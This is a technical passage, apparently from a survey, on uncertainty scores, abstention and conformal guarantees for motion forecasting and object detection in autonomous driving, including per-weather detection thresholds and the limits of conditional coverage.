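Malinin and colleagues judge the score with a retention curve, which is closely related to the risk-coverage curve. They replace forecasts with the path the vehicle actually took, starting with the most uncertain forecasts, as if a human had stepped in with a perfect answer. Each replaced forecast counts as zero error, and the average still covers all cases, so the height of the curve is the selective risk multiplied by the acceptance rate.

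A retention curve can never rise as the model abstains more, so it doesn't show when abstaining increases the error rate among the accepted images. In the earlier example of ten images with mistakes in fifth, eighth and tenth place, selective risk rose from 14% to 20% when the model answered five images instead of seven. The retention curve is at 10% in both cases, because it divides the one remaining mistake by all ten images.

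The area under either curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. For the ten images, the area under the risk-coverage curve is the average of the selective risks at the ten possible acceptance rates, or 0.128. It would be 0.065 if the three mistakes were accepted last, and 0.30 on average if the order were random. On a retention curve, random ordering produces a straight line from the full error down to zero, so its area is half the average error. Ideal ordering removes the largest errors first.

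Both areas depend on the model's accuracy as well as on how well the score orders the inputs, so halving every error halves the area even if the order stays the same. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) therefore compares confidence scores only on the same fixed model. It also reports partial areas up to a chosen acceptance rate, because medical users often care more about low error than about answering many cases. Driving requires good performance at high acceptance rates instead. Malinin and colleagues, for example, want to reject no more than 5% of inputs.

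### Forecast errors in Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv

The ensemble's average error, weighted by its confidence in each path, was 1.03 metres in dry Moscow and 1.30 metres on the shifted data. Its error at the end of the five seconds was 2.24 metres in dry Moscow and 2.96 metres on the shifted data.

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, replaced the ensemble with a single newer forecaster based on the HiVT network. They added a small network that predicts the forecaster's error from its internal features, and a Gaussian mixture model that measures how unusual those features are compared with the training data. Neither addition changes the forecasts, so different scores can be compared on the same errors.

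| Forecaster | Uncertainty score | Area, dry Moscow | Area, shifted | Area, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | averaged log-probabilities | – | – | 0.258 |
| HiVT-based | averaged path confidences | 0.421 | 0.525 | 0.440 |
| HiVT-based | unusualness of features | 0.436 | 0.462 | 0.440 |
| HiVT-based | predicted error | 0.222 | 0.272 | 0.232 |

Random ordering of the HiVT-based forecasts gives an area of 0.536 and ideal ordering gives 0.190, so ordering by predicted error achieves 88% of the possible improvement. The random-ordering area is exactly half of the forecaster's 1.072-metre average error, so removed cases count as zero here too, although Wiederer and colleagues describe the curve as an average over the remaining cases only. The ensemble's average error was almost the same, at 1.082 metres, so its larger area mostly reflects poorer ordering.

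The ordering also worked nearly as well in the new cities. The area for the predicted error is 23% larger on the shifted data, but the average error is also 20% larger, rising from 1.03 to 1.23 metres. As a fraction of the area for random ordering, the area for the predicted error rises only from 43% to 44%.

The ensemble did less well on a second error measure, which Malinin and colleagues introduced because weighted distance can reward the wrong forecast. At a T-junction where a car is equally likely to turn left or right, a model can score well on weighted distance by forecasting that the car will go straight on, even though it will turn. The second measure is based on likelihood and penalizes large misses much more heavily. By this measure, the ensemble's average error rose by 65% on the shifted data, but the area rose by 83%, from 9.2 to 16.9, so the ordering probably got worse as well.

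A lower average error does not guarantee a better ordering either. Another ensemble, built from a different kind of network, had a lower average error than the first on the likelihood measure (56.7 against 65.2) but a worse area (15.2 against 10.6).

### Recognising a new city is a different task

An uncertainty score might also reveal that a scene comes from an unfamiliar place. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, which is 50% for random scores. The five-network ensemble got 52.1%, and the predicted error, the best score for ranking mistakes, got 52.3%. The Gaussian mixture got 56.8%.

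De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, raised this to 71.0%. A car cannot check a forecast until the future arrives, so they split the five observed seconds in half and train an extra network to forecast the second half from the first, which makes its error available immediately. Their score is the size of the error's gradient, which measures how strongly the error responds to small changes in the values entering the network's last layer. The error itself is little better than chance at spotting new cities, with an AUROC of 51%.

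The direction of this score is not reliable. On another dataset, Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues removed certain manoeuvres, such as left turns, from the training data and treated them as unfamiliar in testing. These unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern on Shifts. The researchers suspect that training had not converged. An engineer cannot set a threshold for the score without knowing whether high or low values indicate unfamiliar cases.

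They did not publish a retention curve, so the 71.0% is not evidence that the score identifies bad forecasts. A simulator experiment at intersections comes closer to showing this, because the score one second before impact separated crashes from safe episodes with an AUROC of 96.1%, compared with 64.3% for a standard method that tries to reconstruct the observed path.

Liang and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a weaker goal than rejecting errors. Even a perfect detector keeps the model's mistakes on familiar inputs, and it may also discard unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly. The Shifts results illustrate this. The published averages imply that about a fifth of the test forecasts are shifted. Rejecting only those would reduce the HiVT-based forecaster's average error from 1.07 to 1.03 metres, a 4% improvement from declining 20% of cases. If the order within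 the shifted and unshifted groups were random, the area under the retention curve would be about 0.52, hardly better than the 0.536 for a fully random order.

Detecting distribution shift is still useful for recognizing when an error bound does not apply, as when a bound from dry Moscow is used in Ann Arbor. A score that ranks errors well may not reveal this. A vehicle can tell from its position and a rain sensor that it is in Ann Arbor in the rain, so a detector would be more valuable for changes that nobody anticipated.

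### Street scenes in fog, rain and snow

In semantic segmentation, a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on three such models in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, using street images from Cityscapes and from ACDC, a dataset of fog, night, rain and snow. They treat each connected region of one predicted class as a separate prediction, which fails if it does not overlap any true region of that class. Their simplest score is a failure probability from a statistical model fitted to 300 other Cityscapes images, using features such as a region's size, shape and class.

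They then rejected the tenth of regions with the highest failure probability in each image.

| System | AUROC, Cityscapes | AUROC, ACDC | Failures among accepted regions, Cityscapes | Failures among accepted regions, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 0.812 | 0.740 | 36.0% | 54.4% |
| DeepLab | 0.838 | 0.744 | 24.5% | 56.5% |
| OCRNet | 0.839 | 0.788 | 26.7% | 48.2% |

AUROC here is the probability that a failed region has a higher score than a sound one. In bad weather it fell for every system, and about half of the accepted regions were wrong. These figures count each region equally, regardless of size, and some regions are only a few pixels, so most of an image could be right even when most of its regions are wrong. DeepLab also split images into more regions in bad weather, about 125 per image compared with 93 on Cityscapes.

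Kang and colleagues also tried an adapted version of MetaSeg, an existing method for predicting such failures. For DeepLab on Cityscapes, MetaSeg had a better AUROC, 0.8420 against 0.8375, but left more failures among the accepted regions, 24.709% against 24.464%. This is possible because AUROC depends on how all pairs of regions are ranked, whereas abstention depends only on which regions are rejected at one threshold. Suppose two regions out of ten are failures and the system rejects the most suspicious one. Score A ranks the failures first and eighth in suspicion, and score B ranks them second and third. B has the better AUROC, 0.875 against 0.625, but leaves two failures among the nine accepted regions, while A leaves one.

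The measured difference is tiny, and its 95% interval barely excludes zero (0.004 to 0.475 percentage points). The two measures also weight the data differently: AUROC pools the regions from all images, so images with more regions count for more, while the failure rate weights every image equally. Kang and colleagues do not claim to know which of these effects explains the reversal. The ten-region example is enough to establish the general point without their result.

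Ranking by the entropy of the failure probability made a larger difference, leaving 26.4% failures in the same test. Entropy is highest when failure is as likely as not, so the system rejects doubtful regions and keeps those that are almost certainly wrong. Better training data would not fix this, because the score measures uncertainty about failure instead of the probability of failure.

### Calibrated probabilities can still rank errors badly

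Calibrating a confidence score, so that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, does not necessarily make it useful for abstention. A classifier that is right on 70% of images and reports 70% confidence for every one of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores provide no basis for choosing which images to decline.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the shortfall against an ideal selector that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If a is the model's accuracy on all inputs and c is the acceptance rate, then

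ideal accuracy = 1 when c ≤ a, and a/c when c > a.

The selective-classification gap is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy on accepted inputs. In the ten-image example, a is 70%. At an acceptance rate of 50%, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 80% (four of five images), so the gap is 20 percentage points. At an acceptance rate of 80%, the ideal accuracy is 87.5% and the actual accuracy is 75%, so the gap is 12.5 points.

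Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources. Some outcomes can't be predicted from the input, such as which way a car will turn when its driver does not indicate. The model may be too simple to make the best prediction, or the score may rank inputs incorrectly. A small test sample adds noise, and the fifth source is imperfect training combined with distribution shift.

They present the sum of these terms as an upper limit on the gap, but the inequality fails as printed. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" 30% of the time whatever the input, and a model always answers "yes". At an acceptance rate of 30%, the gap is 70 points. With unlimited test data and no shift, the formulas for unpredictability, model error and ordering give 30, 0 and 0. The problem is the model-error formula, which gives zero whenever the model answers "yes", right or wrong. If it instead measured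 how far the model falls short of the best possible prediction, it would give 40 and the limit would hold.

Their argument about calibration does not depend on this formula. Many calibration methods apply one increasing function to every score. If confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 become 0.90, 0.80 and 0.65, their order stays the same, so at any given acceptance rate the model accepts the same inputs and makes the same mistakes. Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, can reorder inputs slightly when there are more than two classes. In tests on the CIFAR-100 photographs, it improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged, whereas averaging five networks reduced the gap the most. Calibration still matters for Chow's rule, which compares a probability with a ratio of costs, but calibrating only moves the system along its risk-coverage curve without improving the curve.

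Rabanser and Papernot also found that the gap grows under distribution shift. It widened as they corrupted photographs more severely, and when they gave a cancer-detection model images from a different hospital. The driving results are mostly consistent with this, since all three segmentation systems ranked failures less well in bad weather. The exception is the predicted-error score on Shifts, whose ordering hardly deteriorated in Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. The size of the shift alone therefore does not determine whether the gap grows, so a growing gap is a risk to test for in each system.

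### From a curve to an operating domain

These experiments can help an engineer choose a score for ranking forecasts, but a good ranking is not enough to decide where the vehicle may drive. Based on the Shifts results, the best candidate is a network that predicts the forecaster's error. It adds only 0.09 milliseconds to each forecast.

The curves fix the acceptance rate, which is a problem because a car has to use a fixed threshold. Rejecting the worst 5% on Shifts means rejecting the worst 5% of a mixture that is four-fifths dry-weather Moscow data. In Ann Arbor snow, the same threshold might reject far more forecasts or far fewer. The segmentation study fixes the rate for each image, rejecting a tenth of the regions, so even an unusable image taken in thick fog keeps nine tenths of its regions. This rule can remove unreliable regions from an image, but it cannot exclude fog from the domain.

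The areas are also measured averages, so they don't bound the failure rate. Certifying a condition would require a binomial bound on fresh accepted cases from that condition. Shifts labels each scene with its weather, so the cases are easy to count. Its full pool of 50,000 evaluation scenes includes 2,985 in snow, 1,751 in rain and 990 in sleet. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 2,995 cases without a failure, so none of the three conditions has enough scenes, even if the model accepted them all and never failed. Counting individual vehicles instead would overstate the number of independent cases, because vehicles in the same scene share a road, a traffic light and often a queue.

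The engineer would also have to define a failure, because an average error of one metre matters little for a car on the far side of a wide junction but a great deal for one merging just ahead. For motion forecasts, an alternative to abstaining is to give the planner a conformal region around each forecast and let it avoid that region.

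## Conformal guarantees for detecting road users, and the objects they leave out

A planner can avoid a pedestrian's forecast position only if the car has detected the pedestrian. An object detector takes a camera image and proposes hundreds or thousands of rectangular boxes, each with a confidence score and a probability for every class, such as person, car or bicycle. It then removes boxes that largely duplicate one with a higher confidence score, and keeps the remaining boxes that score above a threshold.

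Engineers can calibrate this output by replacing the single class label with a set of labels, adding a margin around each box, or choosing the confidence threshold. Label sets and margins apply only to objects the detector reports, and the threshold determines which objects those are.

### Class sets, then box intervals

In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024), Timans, Straehle and colleagues calibrate the predicted class labels and then the edges of the bounding boxes. They tested this method on six classes of road user, using everyday photographs from COCO and street scenes from Cityscapes and BDD100K.

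1. For each class, calibrate a probability threshold so that the label set contains the true class at least 99% of the time.
2. For each class, calibrate a margin for each of the four edges, so that all four true edges fall inside their intervals at least 90% of the time.
3. For a new object, form the label set and use the largest margin that any class in it requires.

If the label set is {person, bicycle} and the margins for one edge are 12 and 20 pixels, the method uses 20. This makes the interval wide enough even if the detector's first guess was the wrong class. The method calibrates each class separately, so accurate boxes around thousands of easy cars cannot offset badly placed boxes around bicycles.

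Timans and colleagues multiply the two probabilities to get a combined guarantee of 89.1%. This assumes that label errors and box errors are independent, which is doubtful because a half-hidden cyclist makes both more likely. Adding the two failure probabilities doesn't require this assumption and still gives a guarantee of 89%.

The intervals for a box's four edges need a correction, because four separate 90% intervals might all be right only 60% of the time. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, calibrates each edge at 97.5%. It tends to be too cautious because errors on the four edges often occur together. Timans and colleagues prefer "max-rank", which ranks each object's error on every edge and calibrates on its worst rank. In tests of the box step alone on COCO, the Bonferroni intervals averaged 103 pixels wide and covered 94% of boxes, while the max-rank intervals averaged 55 pixels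 and covered 88%.

That 88% is slightly below the target. Timans and colleagues attribute such deviations to factors like the size of the calibration set, but with an exact conformal method, a small set makes coverage vary more around the target without lowering its average over 100 random splits. Max-rank may be the cause, because it takes four margins from the same scores. This can lower coverage by a percentage point or two when a class has few calibration objects, and COCO's validation images contain only 283 buses. The shortfall is still minor compared with that of uncalibrated methods, such as intervals based on the disagreement among five detectors, which covered only 21% of boxes.

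A fixed margin is also the same size for near and distant objects. The table compares it with a margin scaled by the disagreement among five detectors. Both use the Bonferroni correction.

| Dataset | Margin | Coverage, all | Coverage, small objects | Coverage, large objects | Mean interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | fixed | 94% | 99.9% | 86% | 103 pixels |
| COCO | scaled | 94% | 93% | 94% | 91 pixels |
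| Cityscapes | fixed | 93% | – | 88% | 85 pixels |
| Cityscapes | scaled | 92% | – | 92% | 102 pixels |
| BDD100K | fixed | 91% | 99.9% | 77% | 51 pixels |
| BDD100K | scaled | 91% | 87% | 93% | 64 pixels |

On BDD100K, the fixed margin covered 91% of boxes overall but only 77% of large ones. Objects that look large are often the closest to the car, so the margin failed more often where an error leaves the least time to react. Scaling corrected most of this imbalance, but the guarantee applies only to classes, not sizes.

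Running five detectors on every image takes a lot of computation. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, use one detector that predicts a position and a standard deviation for each edge. They divide each calibration error by the predicted standard deviation and use these scaled errors to set a multiplier. For a new object, each edge's margin is the multiplier times its standard deviation. If the multiplier is 3, an edge with a standard deviation of 2 pixels gets a margin of 6 pixels, and one with a standard deviation of 10 pixels gets a margin of 30.

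On three driving datasets (KITTI, BDD and CODA), scaled margins improved the overlap with the true boxes by up to 19% compared with fixed margins. They also reduced the interval score, which penalizes both wide intervals and misses, by up to 39%, without reducing coverage. Scaled margins still did better in a test where the calibration and test images came from different domains, so the conformal guarantee no longer applied.

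### Objects that drop out of the calculation

All these margins apply only to objects the detector has found. Timans and colleagues discard boxes with a confidence below 0.5, then pair true objects with the remaining boxes. A pair must have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5, meaning that the area the two boxes share is at least half the total area they cover together. They exclude objects without a matching box from both calibration and testing, and acknowledge that their guarantee does not account for undetected objects.

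Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians and the intervals cover 90% of those. Only 72 of the 100 pedestrians then have a valid interval. If the engineer raises the confidence threshold and the detector finds only the 50 easiest pedestrians, coverage of detected pedestrians is still 90% after recalibration, and the intervals probably become narrower. The system looks better by these two measures, although it misses half the pedestrians.

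The car also cannot identify which of its predicted boxes the guarantee covers. A box around a shadow gets an interval too, and nothing in the image shows that the box matches no real object.

### Conformal risk control

A guarantee that includes missed objects has to handle partial failures, such as finding four of five pedestrians. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends split conformal prediction to losses that measure these failures, for example the share of an image's pedestrians that the detector misses. The engineer chooses a setting that runs from strict to loose, such as a confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it looser, so the detector keeps more boxes.

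The method requires exchangeable images and a loss that never exceeds some bound B. The loss must not increase as the setting is loosened, and at the loosest setting it must be at most the chosen limit α on every image. There is also a technical continuity condition. The rule is to use the strictest setting that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the n calibration images) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new image is then at most α. To see why, suppose we knew the new image's loss at every setting. We could then find the strictest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 images is at most α. This setting does not depend on which image is new, and by exchangeability each image is equally likely to be the new one. The new image's expected loss at this setting therefore equals the expected average over all n + 1 images, which is at most α.

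In practice the new image's loss is unknown, so the rule substitutes the worst case, B. Any setting that passes with B would also pass with the true loss, so the rule's setting is always at least as loose as the ideal one. Loosening never increases the loss, so the limit also holds for the rule's setting.

In a made-up example, 49 calibration images each contain at least one pedestrian. The loss for each image is the share of its pedestrians missed, so the largest possible loss, B, is 1. With a limit of 10%, the rule becomes (total loss + 1)/50 ≤ 0.1.

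| Confidence threshold | Total loss | Average loss | (Total loss + 1)/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9.5 | 19.4% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 12.2% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 9.2% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 7.1% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 4.1% | 6% |

If these are the only candidate thresholds, the rule picks 0.2. At 0.3, the average loss is below 10%, but adding the allowance for the unseen image puts the total over the limit. The summed loss of 3.5 at threshold 0.2 could come from three images in which the detector misses the only pedestrian and one in which it misses one of two pedestrians.

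With more data, the allowance adds little unnecessary caution. For independent images and losses without abrupt jumps at any particular setting, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1). With 1,000 images and B = 1, the expected loss is therefore at most 0.2 percentage points below the limit α. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves on any valid rule of this kind.

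When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that its guarantee likewise holds on average over both calibration sets and new cases.

The condition that loosening must not increase the loss rules out some familiar measures. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, note that enlarging a box can never reduce the share of the object it covers but can reduce the IoU. For example, a box that exactly fits an object 100 pixels square has an IoU of 1. Adding 20 pixels on every side lowers the IoU to 0.51, even though the box still covers the whole object.

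The proportion of boxes that are false alarms can also rise or fall as the threshold drops. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can fail almost completely for such losses, with an expected loss close to B. One remedy is to replace the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any lower one. This restores the guarantee, but the result is useful only if the original loss was already nearly monotonic. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that are not monotonic.

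### Limits that no setting can meet

Suppose the remaining loss of 2.0 in the example comes from two lone pedestrians for whom the detector never proposes a box. Even a threshold of zero cannot recover them, so the last column never falls below 6% and a 5% limit cannot be met. More data would shrink the allowance for the unseen image, but with 4,900 images and the same failure rate, the lowest limit that could be met is still about 4.1%. Only a better detector could reduce it much further.

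These two images also violate the condition that the loosest setting must meet the limit on every image. An engineer can satisfy it by adding a setting with zero loss, at which the vehicle treats the whole scene as occupied and triggers its fallback. If the rule picks this setting, the calibration data do not support the limit, which is a reason to exclude those driving conditions from the operating domain.

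Unattainable limits also occur in practice. In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to detecting signals along French railway lines, using 3,414 images from 41 videos. They kept the confidence threshold at 0.3 and enlarged the boxes by a margin. In one version, they calibrated the margin only on signals that the detector had found. In two others, they counted every signal and limited the average uncovered share to 10%, measured by whole signals in one version and by area in the other.

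The table shows how much the boxes had to grow when the margin was a fixed number of pixels. A factor of 2 means roughly twice the width and height.

| Detector | Detected signals only | All signals, whole | All signals, by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, pretrained | 1.35 | unattainable | unattainable |
| DETR, pretrained | 1.81 | unattainable | unattainable |
| DiffusionDet, pretrained | 1.53 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
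| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, fine-tuned | 1.61 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

The fine-tuned YOLOv5m produced few boxes, but they were accurate, so it had the smallest margins of all the detectors when only detected signals counted. A comparison on that measure alone would have favored it. When every signal counted, its margins were the largest of those that were attainable, and its boxes had to be 13 times as wide and high to account for the signals it missed.

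For two of the pretrained detectors, no margin was large enough to meet the 10% limit. If an image contains a signal but the detector produces no box, there is nothing to enlarge and the loss stays at 1. With 1,914 calibration images, 191 such images are enough to make the limit unattainable. Lowering the confidence threshold might have helped, but it was fixed in advance.

Even an attainable limit can make detection look better than it is, because a missed signal counts as covered if the enlarged box of a neighbouring signal reaches it. At a factor of 13, a box 20 pixels wide becomes 260 pixels wide, about a fifth of the image's width. A pedestrian inside such a box would be covered in the statistical sense, but the box would be of little use to a planner in deciding where to steer.

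### Calibrating the threshold as well

In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) calibrate all three parts of the output. Their method, SeqCRC, first sets the confidence threshold and then calibrates the box margins and label sets for the remaining boxes.

The second step depends on the result of the first, and both use the same images, so SeqCRC computes two confidence thresholds. In operation, the detector uses the looser threshold, calculated as if the loss on the new image were the worst possible. SeqCRC uses the stricter threshold, calculated as if that loss were zero, only to calibrate margins and label sets. The ideal threshold lies between them, but calculating it would require knowing the new image's loss. If keeping more boxes never increases the loss, margins large enough for the boxes kept at the stricter threshold are also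 large enough in operation.

That condition may not hold, because each true object is paired with its nearest box and adding a box can make the pairing worse. Andéol and colleagues therefore replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at any looser setting, as described above.

In the main experiments, the first step only counts boxes. An image with three pedestrians incurs no loss if the detector keeps three boxes, even if all three are around parked cars. The second step takes location into account by pairing every true object with a kept box. Missed objects therefore count towards the guarantee, but several objects can share one box, so an object without its own box can again be paired with a neighbour's.

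The definition of "nearest" has a large effect on the results. Andéol and colleagues calibrated on 2,500 COCO images with limits of 5% for boxes and 5% for labels, and published the best result for each way of pairing. These are the figures for DETR:

| Pairing | Boxes kept per image | Growth in box size | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| by position | 26.4 | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| by class | 26.4 | 15.2 | 1.04 |
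| by a mixture of both | 26.4 | 1.40 | 8.7 |

Pairing by position gives tight boxes but label sets that contain more than half of COCO's 80 classes, while pairing by class gives nearly unique labels but enormous boxes. Mixing the two is a reasonable compromise, although a set of nine labels may not be enough to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post.

COCO images contain about seven labelled objects on average, so around 19 of the 26 boxes are surplus. SeqCRC does not limit false alarms, because their share does not consistently rise or fall as the threshold changes. In a car, each false alarm could cause needless braking.

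Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, reran SeqCRC with its published code. The combined loss on COCO stayed within its limit in every configuration they tried. The box margins were smaller than published, and they think the most likely cause is how the code rescales boxes when it processes images in batches. For driving, they replaced the box count with a stricter loss, the share of objects in an image that have no matching box above the threshold. They calibrated it separately for each kind of weather, which led to widely varying increases in false alarms, and flagged the loss limits that no threshold can meet.

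### The pedestrian in the vehicle's path

Even this stricter loss gives equal weight to all the objects in an image. Suppose the limit is 10% and a street scene contains ten pedestrians, nine on the pavement and one stepping into the road. A detector that misses only the one in the road has a loss of 0.1 on that image, which is within the limit. If that person were alone in the scene, missing them would give a loss of 1. Averaging the share of missed objects therefore gives a pedestrian less weight in a crowd, regardless of the danger they are in.

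Andéol and colleagues observe in the railway study that, as with marginal coverage, good results on easy images can offset bad ones on difficult images. Empty images make this worse because their loss is zero. If four fifths of the images contain no pedestrians, the detector can miss half the pedestrians in the remaining fifth and still have an average loss of 10%. Calibrating only on images that contain a pedestrian removes the effect of empty images.

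Conformal risk control lets the engineer choose a more relevant loss. For example, the loss could be 1 if the detector misses anyone in the strip of road the car will cover in the next three seconds, and 0 otherwise. This loss is bounded and never increases as the threshold drops, so the same proof applies.

Only images with someone in that strip are useful for calibration, and a limit of 0.1% again requires at least 999 of them, from separate drives. Recorded drives contain few such moments, since drivers try to avoid them. The strip also depends on the planned path, so changing the planner changes which pedestrians count and requires a new calibration.

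## One detection threshold for all weather, or one for each condition

Marginal coverage can be exactly on target even when a method fails in a rare condition. If 95% of a vehicle's camera images are clear, with 92% coverage, and 5% are foggy, with 52% coverage, marginal coverage is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%.

Coverage in fog could be even lower. The bound on coverage for accepted inputs also applies to driving conditions. If the permitted miss rate is α, coverage in a condition that makes up a share p of the driving is at least 1 − α/p. With α = 0.1, this guarantees at least 80% coverage in a condition that makes up half the driving, but gives no guarantee for a condition that makes up a tenth or less.

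Conformal risk control also limits only an average. The obvious remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each condition.

### A miss limit in fog, rain, sand and snow

Taylor and colleagues tested this remedy on YOLOv8x, a general-purpose detector that they left unchanged. They used 889 traffic photographs from DAWN, a bad-weather dataset: 256 in fog, 187 in rain, 243 in blowing sand and 203 in snow. They set a 20% limit on the average share of missed objects per image, and randomly split the photographs into calibration and test halves 200 times.

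With one threshold for all four kinds of weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit there in 98% of the splits. With separate thresholds, it missed 18.8% to 19.4% of objects in each kind of weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

These results are close to what we would expect from the formula. With half of the foggy photographs (128), the average calibration loss can be at most 19.4% after the allowance for the unseen image. With the rainy ones, about 93, it can be at most 19.1%.

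The samples are small, though, and an engineer would calibrate only once. If the share of missed objects per foggy image has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average over 128 images has a standard error of 2.2 points. A threshold that looks right on the calibration set could then easily miss 21% or 22% of objects in use. Taylor and colleagues do not report how often the separate thresholds exceeded the limit in individual splits. DAWN also contains near-duplicate photographs, which they kept on the same side of each split, so it has fewer independent cases than images.

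### The price of the limit at night

They repeated the test on BDD100K, the larger collection of American street scenes. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would leave almost no room to drive if the planner treated them all as real objects.

The 20% limit on missed objects is close to the best the detector can do. Meeting it requires lowering the confidence threshold so far that most of the additional boxes contain nothing. Even at a threshold of 0.001, the detector misses 11% to 18% of the objects, so a 10% limit would be unattainable.

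A detector trained on night driving would give better results, as would a loss that counted only the objects that matter. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) report in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* that about 70% of the labelled vehicles in BDD100K's night-time city images are less than 64 pixels high, in images 720 pixels high. Many of the misses may therefore be distant cars.

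Taylor and colleagues dislike having the number of false alarms as an output that nobody chose. They propose a setting λ, the number of false alarms that the user would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability p of containing a real object, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. The cheaper choice is to keep the box when

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

With λ = 10, the detector keeps every box with at least a 9.1% chance of being real.

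By this combined cost, separate thresholds for each kind of weather bring no benefit, scoring between 0.98 and 1.03 times the cost of a single threshold. This is consistent with the result in fog, because minimizing the combined cost and limiting misses in each condition are different goals. A box with a 9.1% chance of being real is worth the same in fog as in sunshine, so a single threshold gives the lowest combined cost if the probabilities are accurate. A miss limit for each condition makes the detector accept boxes that are less likely to be real wherever objects are hard to see. The miss limit is more useful for declaring an operating domain because it can be stated and checked without agreeing on how heavily to weigh a missed pedestrian.

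The probabilities were also less accurate in fog. Among boxes near the 9.1% cut in DAWN's foggy images, 17% were real, so the rule would discard objects it should keep. In the November 2026 paper, Taylor and colleagues plan to calibrate λ for each condition with conformal risk control. This would restore a guarantee on misses, but it would again require knowing the weather, which the rule otherwise avoids.

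### Which weather is it?

A car with one threshold for fog and another for rain has to identify the weather to choose between them. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera image, but their estimators failed to isolate fog. In *BDD100K* (2018), which introduced the dataset, a neural network averaged only 50% to 60% accuracy at identifying the weather and the type of scene. Current models should do better, but haze turns into fog gradually, so even people labelling images would disagree about where to draw the line.

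One solution is to define the groups by the car's own instrument outputs, such as the weather label from an onboard classifier. A threshold calibrated on images that the classifier labels as foggy has a valid guarantee for future images with the same label. But foggy images that the classifier misses then count as clear. If 5% of images are foggy and the classifier recognizes three fifths of them, the remaining 2% fall into a "clear" group that makes up about 97% of all images. The detector could fail on all of these missed foggy images without exceeding a 10% limit for that group.

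The car could also use the lowest of the calibrated thresholds everywhere. Lowering a threshold never increases misses, so this meets the limit in every condition without a condition label, but it causes more false alarms in the other conditions. At least the distinction that matters most in BDD100K, between day and night, needs only a clock or a light sensor.

### Why coverage cannot hold for every input

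Coverage with a single fog threshold is still an average over thin and thick fog. Ideally, coverage would be 90% for each individual input, which is called full conditional coverage. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that this is impossible in any useful form without assumptions about the data.

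The proof uses a hypothetical change to the world that would not show up in the calibration data. Suppose a method draws a disc around a pedestrian's forecast position, and the disc is usually 1.4 metres when the sun is 4.13 degrees above the horizon and visibility is 212 metres.

1. Choose a range of conditions around this point so narrow that it makes up one millionth of all driving. With 1,000 calibration cases, the probability that none falls in the range is 99.9%.
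2. Imagine a second world that is identical except within this range, where pedestrians may end up anywhere within a kilometre.
3. The calibration data will almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method draws the same disc.
4. In the second world, that disc nearly always misses the pedestrian. A method with 90% coverage at every input in every possible world therefore cannot draw a small disc here in either world.

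The same argument works for any distance, not just a kilometre, and at almost any point, so no finite disc can guarantee coverage. In Vovk's version of the theorem, a method with 90% conditional coverage must give an infinitely large set at least 90% of the time. For classification, each label must be in the set with a probability of at least 90%, so a method for ten classes returns at least nine labels on average. Returning all ten labels 90% of the time and none otherwise would give the same guarantee without a camera.

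The theorem applies only to inputs that never recur exactly, such as camera images or precise sun angles. Fog, recorded as a category, recurs in the calibration data, so a method can learn how large the errors in fog are. The theorem also covers only guarantees that must hold for any data. If errors change smoothly with conditions, a method can learn from similar cases, and Lei and Wasserman prove that coverage can then approach its target at every input as the data grow. Errors may not change smoothly for a camera that works well until the low sun enters the frame.

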